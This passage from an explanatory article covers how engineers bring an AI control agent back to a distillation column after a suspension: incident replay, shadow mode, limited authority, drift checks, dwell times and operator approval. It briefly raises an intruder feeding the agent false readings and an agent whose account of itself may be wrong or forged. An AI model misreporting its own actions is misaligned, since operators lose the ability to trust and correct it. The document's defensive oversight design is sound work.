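Replaying the incident is probably the most useful of these for a plant. If an intruder fed the agent false level readings, engineers can send the same readings through the new checks and see whether the DCS suspends the agent within a minute or so. They should also vary the readings and their timing, because a check that catches the original attack can miss a slightly different one.

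These steps depend on someone first finding the cause. The agent's explanation may be wrong or forged. The opinion piece in TechRadar recommends treating an agent's account of itself as an unverified claim and relying instead on logs kept by the system that receives its actions. For the column, those logs are the DCS's record of every setpoint it received and every level reading it sent.

NIST (2026), a draft guide for manufacturers, is closer to a plant's situation because it covers cyberattacks on industrial control systems. It calls for a plan to recover and restore operations. The fallback already meets that need if the agent is the only part that is down.

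### From shadow mode to full authority

Passing those checks doesn't show that the agent still controls the column well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out a sequence for introducing a learned controller that also suits returning an agent to control. Engineers first test the controller on scenarios that were not part of its training, then run simulator stress tests and replay on a digital twin, a model that follows the real system. Next, they run the controller in shadow mode and then in a limited deployment. They deploy it fully after they have tested monitoring and the return to the previous controller.

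In shadow mode, the agent calculates its actions as usual, but the DCS only records them while the PID controller keeps running the column. After 48 hours, engineers have 2,880 proposed setpoints to compare with the PID controller's. They can look for values outside the permitted range, sudden jumps, and setpoints that would have pushed the level towards a limit. A difference from the PID controller isn't necessarily a mistake, since the company installed the agent to improve on it.

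Shadow mode can't show whether the agent and the column are stable together, because the agent's proposals have no effect on the process. Suppose the agent proposes 22 m³/h to lower the level while the PID controller holds 20. The level doesn't fall as the agent predicted, and an agent that adds up past errors may propose higher and higher flows, the same windup that affects a disconnected PID controller. Engineers can reduce the windup by sending the agent the setpoint actually in force as its "last action", but shadow mode still won't test their stability together.

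The next stage should therefore give the agent limited authority. On the column, the agent could control the distillate flow during day shifts, within the range of 18 to 22 m³/h suggested earlier for a risky handover, with the PID controller ready to take over. The narrow range limits the harm a faulty agent can do, but it also prevents a working agent from setting the 32 m³/h needed in a surge. The DCS should hand control to the PID controller if the agent stays at the edge of its range for more than a few minutes. This stage should also include one deliberate suspension, to show that the operator can still switch the agent off.

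Once the agent has full authority again, the range goes back to 10 to 36 m³/h. Operators may have to wait before changing other targets. If the steam agent was suspended too, the bottom temperature target should stay at 117.0 °C until about a week of data shows that the steam agent has again reduced the temperature's standard deviation to 0.4 °C.

There may not be enough evidence to decide at one of these stages. *DEPLOY-RL* therefore allows three results: deploy the controller, reject it, or abstain and continue with a conventional fallback. Waiting is preferable when the evidence is insufficient, because a wrong decision to deploy can cause a safety violation, while abstaining only means accepting the fallback's poorer performance, a difference of about 4 m³ of distillate a day on the column. The method also puts a statistical limit on the risk of wrongly deploying a controller, but the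 limit covers only the stresses specified for the test, not a disturbance that engineers left out.

### Why an agent can be out of date

An agent that worked well before a suspension may no longer suit the plant a few weeks later. Suppose technicians cleaned the reboiler during an 18-day suspension, so the steam valve opening that used to produce 48 m³/h of condensate now produces 50. If the agent's calculations still use 48 and it sets the distillate flow at 20, the level rises by 33 cm an hour until the agent reacts. The weather, the feed and the instruments can also change. The agent itself can change if it depends on an outside model. Claude Fable 5, for example, returned with an added filter.

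Saul (2026), a presentation by the head of Amazon Web Services' incident response team, advises organisations to document, before an incident, how an AI system degrades and what drift looks like. Drift is a gradual mismatch between a system and the conditions it works in. For the column, engineers could record how accurately the agent predicts the drum level ten minutes ahead when the agent is working well. If the typical error was 2 cm before the suspension and is 5 cm in shadow mode afterwards, the agent is probably out of date. The comparison is fair only if the shadow-mode predictions use the PID controller's setpoints, since those are the ones that affect the level.

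Retraining the agent on data from the missing weeks may not fully solve the problem, because the PID controller was running the column then and the data may contain few examples of the larger or earlier moves the agent used to make. A retrained agent is also a new controller, so it has to be tested in the simulator again.

The length and cause of the suspension therefore determine where the return should start:

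| Suspension | Start of the return |
|---|---|
| Connection lost for a few minutes, nothing else changed | Full authority, after a waiting period and the operator's approval |
| Planned maintenance lasting a day or two | Shadow mode for a shift, then limited authority |
| Several weeks away | Replay of the missed weeks, then shadow mode |
| Changed model or retrained agent | Simulation |
| Security incident | Rebuild from verified copies, then simulation |

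### Automatic return or an operator's decision

The control system could return the agent to control automatically after a brief suspension. The industrial energy system in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* does this once its temperature is back in range. Jäger and colleagues also describe Simplex as switching back to the high-performance controller once the system recovers. Automatic return is convenient if suspensions are frequent, brief and harmless. But the agent may repeat its mistake even after the fallback has brought the temperature back in range.

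Automatic return can also cause repeated switching. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explains that switching too often between two controllers can make a system unstable, even if each controller is stable by itself. Its remedy is a dwell time, the minimum time the fallback must run before the other controller can return. A looser version, the average dwell time, allows some quicker switches if the average interval between switches is long enough.

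A reasonable dwell time for the column is 36 minutes, three times the 12-minute time constant of the level loop. In the earlier example, a link that dropped for four minutes in every ten caused 12 switches an hour. With the dwell time, the PID controller takes over at minute 3 and keeps control until minute 39. The link happens to be working then, so the agent returns, but the link fails at minute 40 and the PID controller takes over again at minute 43. This reduces the switching to 3 times an hour, which is still a nuisance.

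Requiring 36 minutes of uninterrupted, valid setpoints from the agent works better. The faulty link never stays up for more than six minutes, so the agent doesn't return until someone repairs the link. The DCS can also limit automatic returns to two per shift, in case the link fails just after each waiting period ends.

Even with these protections, the column should use the "no return" setting and leave the decision to an operator. The agent stops about 12 times a year, so confirming its return takes little work. The operator may also know about a planned feed change or a suspicious reading that the DCS can't account for. The waiting period is still useful, because the DCS can withhold the prompt until the agent's setpoints have been valid for 36 minutes. Automatic return makes more sense for something like a building's cooling system, where the link may fail for a minute several times a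 week and no operator is on duty at night.
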